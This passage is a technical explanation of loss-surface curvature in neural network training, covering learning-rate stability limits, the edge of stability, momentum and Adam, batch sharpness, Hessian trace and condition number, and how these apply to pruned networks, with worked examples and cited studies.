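Take a quadratic loss and let x be the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ. The slope in that direction is λx, so one step of gradient descent changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

The error shrinks if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1. For a positive λ, that means λ < 2/η. Above this limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. In the running example, the factors are:

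| Eigenvalue | Factor per step, η = 0.5 | Factor per step, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The limit on the largest eigenvalue, 2/η, is 4 at a learning rate of η = 0.5 and 2.86 at η = 0.7. Over ten steps, an initial error of 0.1 along the top eigenvector shrinks to about 0.0001 at the lower rate but grows to 0.26 at the higher one.

The loss can fall at first even when the learning rate is above the limit. Suppose the error starts at 0.1 along both of the first two eigenvectors. At η = 0.7, the loss falls from 0.0200 to 0.0186 on the first step, because it decreases more in the flatter direction than it increases in the steeper one. It rises on every step after that.

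A negative eigenvalue makes 1 − ηλ greater than 1 at every learning rate, so the error along its eigenvector grows without changing sign, even when λmax is small.

Removing w₃ from the running example lowers λmax to 2.62, so η = 0.7 becomes stable. With a fixed quadratic loss, pruning can never lower the limit on the learning rate. This guarantee doesn't hold in a real network, where H depends on the weights, so setting some of them to zero can change the curvature along all the others.

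Momentum changes the limit by adding a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. In the standard version, due to Polyak, the error along an eigenvector follows

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλxₜ + β(xₜ − xₜ₋₁).

At the limit, x flips sign at every step without changing size. Setting xₜ₊₁ and xₜ₋₁ to −xₜ gives ηλ = 2 + 2β, so the limit on λmax is 2(1 + β)/η. With the common choice β = 0.9, this is 3.8/η, almost twice the limit without momentum, because the momentum from each step partly cancels the next gradient step.

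Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the weights. When the weights are swinging back and forth, that point is farther from the minimum, so the gradient is larger and the limit falls to 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)), or about 1.36/η at β = 0.9. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues prove both formulas in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). At η = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the running example converges with Polyak momentum but diverges with Nesterov momentum.

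### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that λmax rarely stays below the limit throughout training, although these formulas suggest choosing a learning rate that keeps it there. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, computing each gradient from all the images, and plotted the training loss and λmax during training.

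With a very small learning rate, 2/600, λmax rose for almost the whole run but stayed below its limit of 600. This rise is called progressive sharpening. With cross-entropy loss, λmax fell again near the end because ℓ″, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output, becomes small once the network assigns high probability to the correct answers.

At η = 0.01, λmax reached its limit of 2/η = 200. The weights then began to swing along the top eigenvector by growing amounts, as the quadratic theory predicts. For about 200 steps, the swings were too small to have much effect on the loss, and then the loss spiked. But the run didn't diverge. λmax stayed at or just above 200, and the loss continued to fall over the long term, with frequent short rises, a regime called the edge of stability. In repeat runs at other learning rates, λmax rose to the new value of 2/η each time and levelled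 off there.

They also lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. λmax started rising at once and stopped at the new limit of 300. Training at the higher learning rate had been holding λmax down. If the data or the architecture had set the earlier limit, lowering the learning rate would not have raised it.

The same pattern appeared in eleven small architectures, in networks with batch normalisation and in a Transformer trained on text. The effect was large in VGG, a standard image classifier, whose λmax rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 in an approximation of training with infinitely small steps. Keeping λmax below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the limit on λmax is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

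Nobody fully understands why sharpening happens, but *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (Yoo, Song and Yun, 2025) lists some conditions that strengthen it: more training data, more layers, larger batches and, for SGD, a smaller learning rate. The effect of width is less clear. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider networks, but Yoo and colleagues found that this may not hold for squared loss. We therefore can't predict from width alone how removing whole neurons will affect sharpening.

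### How training avoids divergence

A loss with only two weights shows how a network can recover from instability. Let

L = ½sx²,

where x and s are both weights. The curvature along x is s, and the slope along s is ½x². Gradient descent therefore lowers s whenever x is not zero, and lowers it faster when x is large.

In an example with η = 0.7, s starts at 3 and x at 0.1. Since s is above the limit of 2.86, x oscillates with growing amplitude. After 14 steps, the size of x has reached 0.24, but the larger oscillations have reduced s to 2.84. This is just below the limit, so the oscillations begin to shrink. If s had been constant, x would have kept growing forever.

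Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, show that the same mechanism operates in general. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector and y the amount by which λmax exceeds 2/η. Near the limit, one step changes them approximately as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(a − ½bx²).

Here a is the rate at which ordinary progress on the loss raises λmax, and b is the squared length of the gradient of λmax with respect to the weights. The two-weight example corresponds roughly to a = 0 and b = 1. When a is positive, the process repeats:

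1. While x is small, λmax rises.
2. Once λmax passes 2/η, the swings grow.
3. When x² exceeds 2a/b, λmax starts to fall.
4. Once λmax is below 2/η, the swings shrink and λmax can rise again.

The quadratic theory does not capture this because it assumes fixed curvature. The correction comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how the curvature changes as the weights move. Gradient descent keeps making progress in the other directions. Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the edge of stability approximately minimises the loss subject to the constraint λmax ≤ 2/η.

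*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) uses this idea to explain why the loss still falls. The paper averages out the swings to get a smooth path through the space of weights. The loss falls steadily along this path, but the training curve shows a higher loss because the weights are swinging around it. A spike in the curve can therefore mean that the swings have grown, even while the loss along the path is still falling. The paper's equations closely predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks.

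The theory of Damian and colleagues assumes that progressive sharpening occurs, that only one eigenvalue is unstable at a time, and that training can follow a well-behaved set of stable points. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, note that this set can break into separate pieces in some very simple networks. They avoid these assumptions by analysing a network with three weights and two inputs, only one of which is relevant to the answer. The large, irrelevant input causes the spikes in the loss, and the relevant one accounts for its long-term fall. They prove that λmax rises past 2/η and then falls back, although they must limit the size of one weight to prevent abnormal behaviour.

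### Why the threshold is 2/η

Self-stabilisation explains what happens near the edge but not why training gets there from an arbitrary starting point. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* offers an answer based on an exact formula. If one step of gradient descent moves the weights by d, the loss changes by

−(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr),

where r is an average of the curvature along the step, with more weight on the start. The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. Adding up all the steps gives

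Σ ‖d‖²(2/η − r) = 2 × (starting loss − final loss).

The right-hand side can't grow without limit, because the training loss can't fall below zero. If the weights keep moving, the sum of ‖d‖² keeps growing, and as long as the loss doesn't diverge, the average of r weighted by ‖d‖² has to approach 2/η. In a test with four learning rates, it did so within 4,000 steps.

The argument has two limits. A run with a very small learning rate can converge before its steps add up to much, so r need not approach 2/η. The formula also describes curvature only along the steps, so λmax must be at least that large somewhere along the path but can be larger.

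Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, found that λmax often exceeds the predicted threshold. They trained a five-layer network with many full-batch optimisers and compared λmax, adjusted for the optimiser where necessary, with the threshold. For plain gradient descent, the typical ratio of λmax to the threshold rose from 0.90 at the lowest learning rate to 1.62 at the highest. For AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, it reached 21. They argue that the steps don't stay aligned with the top eigenvector, so the curvature along them is lower than λmax.

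One proposed measure is the fraction of the improvement predicted by the gradient that is lost to curvature during the actual step. A ratio of 1 means that the step leaves the loss unchanged. This ratio, which is closely related to critical sharpness, usually stayed close to or below 1 for every optimiser tested. A λmax 50% above 2/η is therefore not proof that a run is unstable.

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, the same researchers studied training before it reaches the edge. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and a wide range of learning rates. Momentum makes the weights move further for the same η, so they used an effective learning rate, η/(1 − β) for standard momentum. After this adjustment, the λmax curves for the ten optimisers almost coincided until training came close to the edge. The curves then separated, and λmax settled at a different multiple of one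 over the learning rate for each optimiser.

At the lowest learning rates, λmax ended below its starting value, so sharpening does not happen in every run. This may be partly because every run had the same number of steps, and some of the runs with low learning rates may have ended during the early dip in λmax that often comes before sharpening.

### What mini-batches change

With mini-batches, full-batch λmax usually settles below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a different quantity that settles at 2/η. Each batch B has its own gradient g_B and its own Hessian H_B. Batch sharpness is

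average of g_BᵀH_Bg_B ÷ average of ‖g_B‖²,

where both averages are over random batches. It measures the curvature that SGD meets on each batch as it takes a step based on that batch.

In the running example with the averaged loss, full-batch λmax is 1.5. With one example per batch, g_B points along the eigenvector of H_B whose eigenvalue is 2, so batch sharpness is 2. Full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 1.33, but single-example SGD only up to η = 1. At η = 1.2, full-batch training converges, while the mean squared error of the SGD predictions grows by about half at each step.

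Andreyev and Beneventano trained image classifiers with a range of batch sizes and learning rates. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there whatever the batch size, while full-batch λmax levelled off below that, especially with small batches.

A jagged loss curve can't show whether SGD has reached this edge, because random batch selection makes the weights fluctuate even where the loss surface is flat. In experiments, raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size partway through training distinguished the two cases. Before batch sharpness had reached 2/η, training soon stabilized again after the change. Once batch sharpness had reached that value, the same kind of change caused a large spike in the loss, called a catapult.

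Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower λmax by adding noise to the equations of Damian and colleagues. For λmax to hold steady, the average of x² has to be 2a/b. Noise adds η²σ² to x² at each step, where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector. To balance this, the swings have to shrink slightly on their own, which requires λmax to be below 2/η. The resulting gap is approximately

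ηbσ²/(4a).

Halving the batch size roughly doubles σ², so it should also double the gap if a and b stay the same. Their measurements on three types of image classifier agreed with the formula. A full-batch λmax below 2/η therefore does not mean that an SGD run would stay stable at a higher learning rate.

### Momentum with mini-batches, and Adam

Momentum raises the limit in full-batch training but lowers it with small batches. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − β)/η with small batches. With β = 0.9, this is 0.2/η, one nineteenth of the level for large batches. Momentum adds up the noise from many batches, so the weights behave as if the learning rate were η/(1 − β).

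On a dataset of 8,000 images, "small" meant batches of up to 16. A wide transition separates the two extremes, and much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls within it, so neither formula may apply exactly. Andreyev and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that batch sharpness determines stability when SGD uses momentum. Its level is so far an empirical pattern, seen in fairly simple image classifiers trained with squared error.

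Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, divides the step for each weight by roughly the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Let P be the diagonal matrix of these divisors. The relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, known as the preconditioned sharpness. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that it settles at 38/η in full-batch training with Adam's usual momentum setting of β = 0.9. The number is large because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β before adding it to the momentum.

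The largest eigenvalue of the unpreconditioned Hessian, λmax, usually keeps rising after Adam reaches its edge of stability. When the weights start to swing in a steep direction, the gradients grow, which increases the preconditioner P and shortens the steps. Adam can therefore move into sharper regions where plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate would be unstable. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that the preconditioned curvature accurately predicted loss spikes in a one-dimensional problem.

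| Training method | Quantity that settles | Approximate level | Level with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | λmax | 2/η | – |
| Full-batch, Polyak momentum | λmax | 2(1 + β)/η | 3.8/η |
| Full-batch, Nesterov momentum | λmax | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)) | 1.36/η |
| SGD without momentum | Batch sharpness | 2/η | – |
| SGD with momentum, small batches | Batch sharpness | 2(1 − β)/η | 0.2/η |
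| SGD with Polyak momentum, large batches | Batch sharpness | 2(1 + β)/η | 3.8/η |
| Full-batch Adam | Preconditioned sharpness | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)) | 38/η |

### Comparing a dense network with a sparse one

A pruned network can have a smaller λmax than its dense version because it was trained with a larger learning rate. Suppose full-batch gradient descent brings both networks to the edge of stability, with η = 0.01 for the dense network and η = 0.1 for the pruned one. The dense network would end training with a λmax of about 200 and the pruned one with about 20. The learning rates alone would explain this difference, so it would not show that pruning made the loss flatter. A fair comparison has to use the same optimiser, learning rate, momentum and batch size, and measure both networks at the same point in the learning-rate schedule.

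Two networks with equal λmax may still differ. If both are at the edge of stability with η = 0.01, both will have a λmax near 200, even if one would have risen to 300 and the other to 3,000 under a smaller learning rate. One can test for this by briefly lowering the learning rate on a copy of each network. If λmax starts to climb, the old learning rate was probably limiting it. How fast λmax rises before the edge, and how high it goes when the steps are very small, are more informative about the networks themselves.

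With mini-batches, a difference in λmax can also come from gradient noise. Pruning could change a, b and σ² in the formula of Liao and colleagues. Two networks could have the same batch sharpness but different full-batch λmax, so measuring both is useful. None of this shows which network will do better on new data.

### Restarting training after pruning

λmax is more useful as a warning just before retraining, when the learning rate may be about to jump. The value to check is the λmax of the masked Hessian at the pruned weights, compared with the limit for the optimiser and learning rate that retraining will use at its first step. For Adam, this means the preconditioned sharpness, and resetting Adam's running averages changes P.

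The best evidence on how to interpret the result comes from dense networks. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers, translation models and language models at many learning rates using SGD with momentum. Some models started with a largest eigenvalue above 2/η, went through a short period of instability and then trained normally. The further above this limit a model started, the more likely it was to diverge. One image classifier without batch normalisation diverged within three steps at η = 0.1.

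*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) suggests a maximum learning rate of about 12/λmax for networks with ReLU activations, with λmax measured at initialisation. This would allow λmax to start at up to six times 2/η. This limit is a conjecture that held in many experiments, and a trained network that has just lost most of its weights may behave differently.

Training can also diverge when λmax starts below 2/η. Gilmer and colleagues saw this in several models because λmax rose sharply during the first steps. It is therefore sensible to measure λmax again shortly after retraining begins.

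Rewinding the learning rate makes the check especially relevant. If the ResNet-56 described earlier had been at the edge of stability under plain gradient descent, its λmax before pruning would be 100 times the limit after rewinding. Real runs use SGD, and their λmax may be well below the limit at the final learning rate, so the mismatch is usually smaller. The good results of Renda and colleagues also suggest that training often succeeds despite a high restart rate.

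If λmax is too high, the usual remedy is warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from a low value. Gilmer and colleagues found that λmax often stayed close to 2/η during warmup and fell as the learning rate rose. The classifier that had diverged within three steps trained successfully when they spread the increase over 1,000 steps. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes the same process and finds that with a longer warmup, training first crosses the limit at a lower learning rate.

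### The missing measurements on sparse networks

No published experiment appears to track λmax against 2/η throughout the training of a pruned network. The closest is *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023), which measured λmax only at the end of training and suggests that its sparse networks had not trained long enough to reach a plateau. Piras and colleagues tracked λmax during pruning, but for the Hessian with respect to the importance scores rather than the weights.

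The phrase "edge of stability" can also mislead anyone searching for such evidence, because it has more than one meaning. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses it for the highest sparsity at which the network's Jacobian stays well behaved as signals pass through many layers.

There is still good reason to expect sparse networks to reach the edge of stability. Gradient descent with a fixed mask is ordinary gradient descent on a function with fewer weights, so the 2/η limit and the self-correcting mechanism apply to the masked Hessian. But theory cannot determine whether λmax rises far enough in a sparse network to reach the limit during a normal training run.

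## The trace and the condition number: average sensitivity and speed of convergence

λmax describes the loss only in its steepest-curving direction. The trace measures how much the loss rises when all the weights move a little at random, and on a quadratic loss the condition number κ determines how fast gradient descent can converge.

### The trace as average sensitivity

Start at a minimum and add independent random noise to each weight, with mean zero and variance σ². The gradient is zero there, so the loss rises by about ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the vector of noise. This is a sum of terms ½Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ. When i and j differ, δᵢδⱼ averages to zero. When they are equal, δᵢ² averages to σ². Only the diagonal of H survives, so

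average rise in loss ≈ ½σ² × trace.

In the running example, noise with σ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02 on average. The average squared length of this noise is 0.03, and a step with the same squared length along the top eigenvector would raise the loss by 0.045. The gap is much wider in large networks. In a network with 10 million weights, a trace of 1,000 and a λmax of 100, the average curvature is 0.0001, so a step in the worst direction raises the loss a million times as much as a typical random step of the same length.

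*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines average-case sharpness as the mean rise in loss under Gaussian noise, and worst-case sharpness as the largest rise within a fixed distance. Neither definition uses the Hessian, but for small changes around a minimum they reduce to the trace and λmax respectively, up to constant factors. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* uses noise proportional to the size of each weight. In a pruned network, the removed weights are zero and so receive no noise, which means the measurement needs no separate mask.

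Two losses with the same λmax can differ in sensitivity. *HAWQ-V2* (Dong, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compares 100x² + y² with 100x² + 99y². Both have a λmax of 200, but their traces are 202 and 398, so random noise raises the second loss almost twice as much on average. To find which layers of a network tolerate quantisation (storing weights at lower precision), the paper ranks them by trace divided by number of weights. Its proof assumes that rounding moves the weights equally far along every eigenvector. Random noise does this on average, but real rounding errors may not.

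The same assumption is shakier for pruning, which moves the weights in one particular direction, towards zero. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-Aware Pruning and Optimal Neural Implant*, estimate the loss from removing a group of p weights as

(trace of the group's block of H / 2p) × (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose we remove w₁ and w₂ from the running example and hold w₃ fixed. Their Hessian block is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], which has trace 3. If both weights equal 1 at the minimum, the estimated rise in loss is 1.5 and the true rise is 2.5. If they are 1 and −1, the estimate is still 1.5 but the true rise is 0.5. The trace-based estimate is right on average over directions but can be badly wrong for any one of them. The method still worked well as a ranking. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues kept 10.1% of the weights of VGG16, an image classifier, and accuracy fell only from 93.88%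 to 93.66%.

The trace and λmax often move together. Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*, found that both fell as several image classifiers trained.

### Total trace and trace per kept weight

Each weight contributes one diagonal entry to the trace, so a network with more weights tends to have a larger trace. Pruning removes entries from this sum, so a lower trace afterward may mean only that fewer weights are left to perturb.

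Dividing by the number of kept weights doesn't fully solve the problem, though. For example, two networks might each have 10 million weights and be pruned to 500,000. The curvature might be spread evenly over the weights in one network, but come entirely from a few large eigenvalues that survive pruning in the other.

| | Total trace, dense → pruned | Trace per kept weight, dense → pruned |
|---|---|---|
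| Curvature spread evenly | 10,000 → 500 | 0.001 → 0.001 |
| Curvature in a few surviving eigenvalues | 500 → 500 | 0.00005 → 0.001 |

The first network appears 20 times flatter after pruning when judged by total trace, while the second appears 20 times sharper when judged by trace per kept weight. Both figures are correct, but they measure sensitivity to different perturbations. The expected increase in loss depends on the total trace if every kept weight receives noise of the same variance, and on the trace per kept weight if the whole weight vector takes a random step of fixed length. A study that compares different sparsities should report both.

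The second pattern is plausible. Sagun and colleagues trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 handwritten digits. The large eigenvalues hardly changed as the networks grew, and the extra weights mostly added eigenvalues near zero, which lowers the trace per weight.

Measurements on pruned networks show how much the convention matters. *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation* (McDermott and Parhi, 2025) computed the diagonal of the Hessian for a small image classifier. It compared masks from ordinary iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) with masks from IMP run on distilled data, a few artificial images that summarise the training set.

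| Network | Mean diagonal entry | Mean size, ignoring sign | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.0048 | 0.0067 | −1.85 to 1.34 |
| IMP, 60% sparsity | 0.0051 | 0.0087 | −3.07 to 4.51 |
| IMP, 90% sparsity | 0.0035 | 0.0060 | −6.32 to 6.13 |
| IMP on distilled data, 90% sparsity | 0.0037 | 0.0053 | −2.34 to 1.73 |

McDermott and Parhi don't state whether the mean covers only the kept weights. If it does, ordinary IMP at 90% sparsity lowers the trace per kept weight by 27% and the total trace by 93%. If the mean also counts each removed weight as zero, the total falls by only 27% and the trace per kept weight rises about sevenfold. The table could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether pruning flattened the loss.

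The two masks in the last two rows have almost the same mean, but the entries under ordinary IMP cover a range about three times as wide, which the mean does not capture. Copies of the network with the distilled-data mask ended training in the same basin even when they saw the data in different orders, while copies with the ordinary mask did not. McDermott and Cummings (2023) had already concluded in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Sparse Neural Networks* that smoothness depends mainly on which weights pruning removes, rather than on sparsity as such.

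### When positive and negative curvature cancel

The trace still measures average sensitivity when some eigenvalues are negative, but a small value then no longer means the loss is flat. For example, eigenvalues of 3 and −5 give a trace of −2, although the loss curves strongly in both directions. In *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the trace as a valid indicator of sharpness only where all the eigenvalues are positive.

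The diagonal entries above allow a rough estimate of the cancellation. Negative entries cancelled about 17% of the positive total in the dense network and about 26% under ordinary IMP at 90% sparsity. Part of the drop in the mean therefore came from cancellation, because the average magnitude of the entries fell by only 10%. The true cancellation among eigenvalues is at least as large as these estimates, because each diagonal entry is a weighted average of eigenvalues, in which positive and negative values may already have cancelled.

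*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) found that the sum of the negative eigenvalues grows in proportion to the training loss. Cancellation between positive and negative eigenvalues in the trace should therefore matter little in a well-trained network and more in one that has just been heavily pruned. Zhao and colleagues analyzed an extreme case, a two-layer linear network with squared loss. In that network, the part of the Hessian outside the Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, so it adds nothing to the trace however wrong the predictions are, but it can still raise λmax.

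A simple check is to estimate the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which cannot cancel. It equals the average of ‖Hv‖² over the same random vectors v that Hutchinson's estimator uses, so it needs no further Hessian-vector products. The running example gives 10, which is 3² + 1². Omae and colleagues use this sum to bound λmax:

λmax ≤ mean eigenvalue + √(d − 1) × standard deviation of the eigenvalues,

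where d is the number of weights. The bound for the running example is 3.10, against a true value of 3. It is close when one eigenvalue dominates and loose when many are equally large. Ten eigenvalues of 100 among millions near zero give a bound of about 316.

### How the condition number sets the speed

One step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. With every eigenvalue between λmin and λmax, both positive, the slowest progress is always at one of the two ends. A small learning rate leaves the flattest direction crawling, while a large one makes the steepest direction overshoot. The best compromise gives both ends factors of the same size:

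1 − ηλmin = ηλmax − 1, so η = 2/(λmax + λmin).

Putting this rate back into either side gives the factor by which the error shrinks per step:

(λmax − λmin)/(λmax + λmin) = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

The non-zero eigenvalues of the running example are 3 and 1, so κ = 3 and the best learning rate is 0.5. At that rate each step halves the error, and ten steps reduce it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. Convergence is far slower when the condition number is larger.

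| κ | Factor per step | Steps to cut the error a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 346 |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 | about 34,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999998 | about 3.5 million |

For large κ, the number of steps grows in proportion to κ. With well-tuned Polyak momentum, it grows in proportion to √κ, so a problem with κ = 10,000 takes hundreds of steps instead of tens of thousands.

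κ does not predict divergence, because it is a ratio and does not depend on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes every eigenvalue 100 times larger and leaves κ unchanged, but a learning rate that was safe may now be far above 2/λmax. At η = 0.01, training diverges on a loss with a κ of 1 if its eigenvalues are all 1,000, but converges, very slowly, on a loss with a κ of one million if its λmax is 1. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) similarly shows that uniformly rescaling the weights can set the trace to any positive value without changing the relative sizes of the eigenvalues.

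Pruning can move λmax and κ in opposite directions. In the running example, removing w₃ lowers λmax but more than doubles κ, so at the best learning rate a thousandfold reduction takes 24 steps instead of 10.

The formula also assumes a learning rate tuned for each network. If a dense and a sparse network both train at the same low rate, the slowest factor is 1 − ηλmin for each, and λmax has no effect on it. For large κ, the best rate is barely below the limit of 2/λmax, so a slight increase in curvature would make training unstable. A safer choice is 1/λmax, which takes about twice as many steps.

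### Why a real network has no ordinary condition number

The derivation needs every eigenvalue to be positive. Real networks break this condition in two ways, with negative eigenvalues and with exact zeros.

Some of the Hessian's zero eigenvalues come from the architecture. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The loss is therefore constant under this rescaling, so each hidden neuron contributes a zero eigenvalue at a minimum of the loss. Pruning individual weights doesn't remove these zero eigenvalues, because a pruned weight stays at zero when rescaled. A pruned ReLU network therefore has an infinite condition number at a minimum as long as some hidden neuron keeps both an input and an output.

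*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that the minima of networks with many spare weights form a many-dimensional surface rather than isolated points. The loss is constant along this surface, so the Hessian at a minimum has a zero eigenvalue for each of the surface's dimensions.

Many other eigenvalues are close to zero but not exactly zero. In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) studied a two-layer network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs. With no activation function, 400 of its 460 eigenvalues were exactly zero, because the output layer can undo any rotation or stretching of the hidden layer. They then gradually changed the activation from linear to ReLU by raising a parameter ε from 0 to 1. Of the 400 zero eigenvalues, 20 stayed at zero, one per hidden neuron,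 while the other 380 rose roughly in proportion to ε².

Because the pseudo-condition number ignores exact zeros, it is far larger at ε = 0.001 than at ε = 0, even though the two networks are almost identical. Its denominator is the smallest of 60 substantial eigenvalues at ε = 0, but one of the 380 tiny ones, of order a millionth, at ε = 0.001.

### What the substitutes keep and lose

The pseudo-condition number is still related to convergence speed when the zero eigenvalues are exactly zero. Kühn and Rosenow confirm that the gradient is perpendicular to the exact symmetry directions, which supports the argument of Zhao and colleagues that training does not move along them. In a real spectrum, however, the pseudo-condition number depends on the cut-off below which eigenvalues are treated as zero. When Zhao and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with 20 hidden units, the ratio hardly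 depended on the cut-off at initialisation but depended on it heavily after 100 epochs. A change in the pseudo-condition number during training could therefore partly reflect a change in which eigenvalues are above the cut-off.

The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids the negative eigenvalues but omits the remainder of the Hessian. This remainder is largest when predictions are worst, early in training and after heavy pruning. Zhao and colleagues also leave out the factor ℓ″, so their version suits squared loss but not cross-entropy, which they leave to future work.

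A third option is to divide λmax by a chosen eigenvalue, such as the 900th largest. Lanczos can compute this ratio more reliably, and small numerical errors barely affect it. However, the ratio no longer describes the slowest direction, so the convergence formula does not apply to the whole network. The choice of eigenvalue also needs a reason. Kühn and Rosenow had a reason to choose the 900th in a three-layer network with 410,880 weights trained on CIFAR-10. They rescaled the images so that 100 input directions had equal variance and the rest had very little. Theory then predicted 900 steep directions, and the eigenvectors did change character after about the 900th. With the original images, the transition was gradual, so there was no obvious eigenvalue to choose.

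Ratios of extreme eigenvalues are even less reliable when measured on small batches. *Approximate Fisher Information Matrix to Characterise the Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) computed the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value during training and found individual measurements too noisy to be useful. Only a running total of the ratio over epochs ranked training methods reliably.

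### A bound for a two-layer linear network

Zhao and colleagues derived a formula that shows where bad conditioning comes from. Their simplest case is a network that computes WVx, where V maps d inputs to m hidden units and W maps these to k outputs. The hidden layer must be wider than both the input and the output. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs, so that its eigenvalues measure how strongly the data vary in each direction. Let σmax and σmin be a matrix's largest and smallest singular values, which measure how much it stretches different directions. Then the pseudo-condition number of the Gauss-Newton matrix is at most

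κ(Σ) × [σmax(W)² + σmax(V)²] / [σmin(W)² + σmin(V)²].

The sum has one term for each layer. A change to V reaches the output through W, so its effect depends on the singular values of W. A change to W acts on the hidden signals that V produces, so its effect depends on V. The Gauss-Newton matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the sum of two matrices, one for each kind of change. The largest eigenvalue of a sum is at most the sum of the largest eigenvalues, and the smallest is at least the sum of the smallest. Dividing the first limit by the second gives the bound.

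For example, suppose κ(Σ) = 4, the squared singular values of W run from 0.5 to 2, and those of V run from 1 to 3. The bound is then 4 × 5/1.5, or about 13. If damage to W lowers its smallest squared singular value to 0.0001, W's squared condition number rises to 20,000, but the bound rises only to 20, because V is well conditioned and still carries signals in every direction.

Badly scaled data makes the bound large whatever the weights are. If the inputs have 100 times as much variance in one direction as in another, κ(Σ) is at least 100 and so is the bound. Whitening, which rescales the inputs to have equal variance in every direction, brings κ(Σ) down to 1. Zhao and colleagues found that the conditioning of the data had a nearly proportional effect in practice, and that batch normalisation also helped.

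With more layers, products of weight matrices replace W and V. At a fixed width, κ at initialisation grew roughly with the square of the depth. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced κ. Under a simplifying assumption about how the layers align, a skip connection adds a constant to every singular value. For example, adding 1 to singular values of 0.1 and 2 reduces their ratio from 20 to 2.7.

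### Why wider layers help, and when they may not

At initialisation, the entries of V are random. The singular values of a random m × d matrix lie roughly between √m − √d and √m + √d, times a common scale. With a standard initialisation and a wide hidden layer, V dominates the bound, so the factor multiplying κ(Σ) is about

[(√m + √d)/(√m − √d)]².

For 100 inputs, this factor is 34 with 200 hidden units, 9 with 400 and 1.5 with 10,000. Each hidden unit takes a random mixture of the inputs. With few units, some input directions are only weakly represented by chance, but with many units the differences average out. Removing half of 400 random hidden units would raise the factor from 9 to 34. Removing scattered weights has no such simple effect, because the width stays the same but the entries are no longer uniformly random.

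Evidence that width helps networks with activation functions is mixed. Zhao and colleagues trained ReLU networks of different widths on 1,000 handwritten digits, and the wider ones had a lower κ and converged faster. They tuned the learning rate for each width, which is the right comparison for testing the theory, but this meant that the narrowest networks trained at 0.3 and the others at 0.5. Some of the difference in speed may therefore come from a lower λmax rather than a lower κ. In another experiment, with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of negative signals through, κ at initialisation rose with width. The benefit of width is thus a result for linear networks that extends to only some non-linear ones.

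### How much the value at initialisation can predict

An obvious objection is that κ describes the curvature at one point, while training passes through thousands. Zhao and colleagues accept that it is a very local property but argue that it still affects the early phase. If the learning rate is at most 1/λmax and the smallest curvature at step i is μᵢ, the squared distance to the minimum after t steps is at most the starting value times

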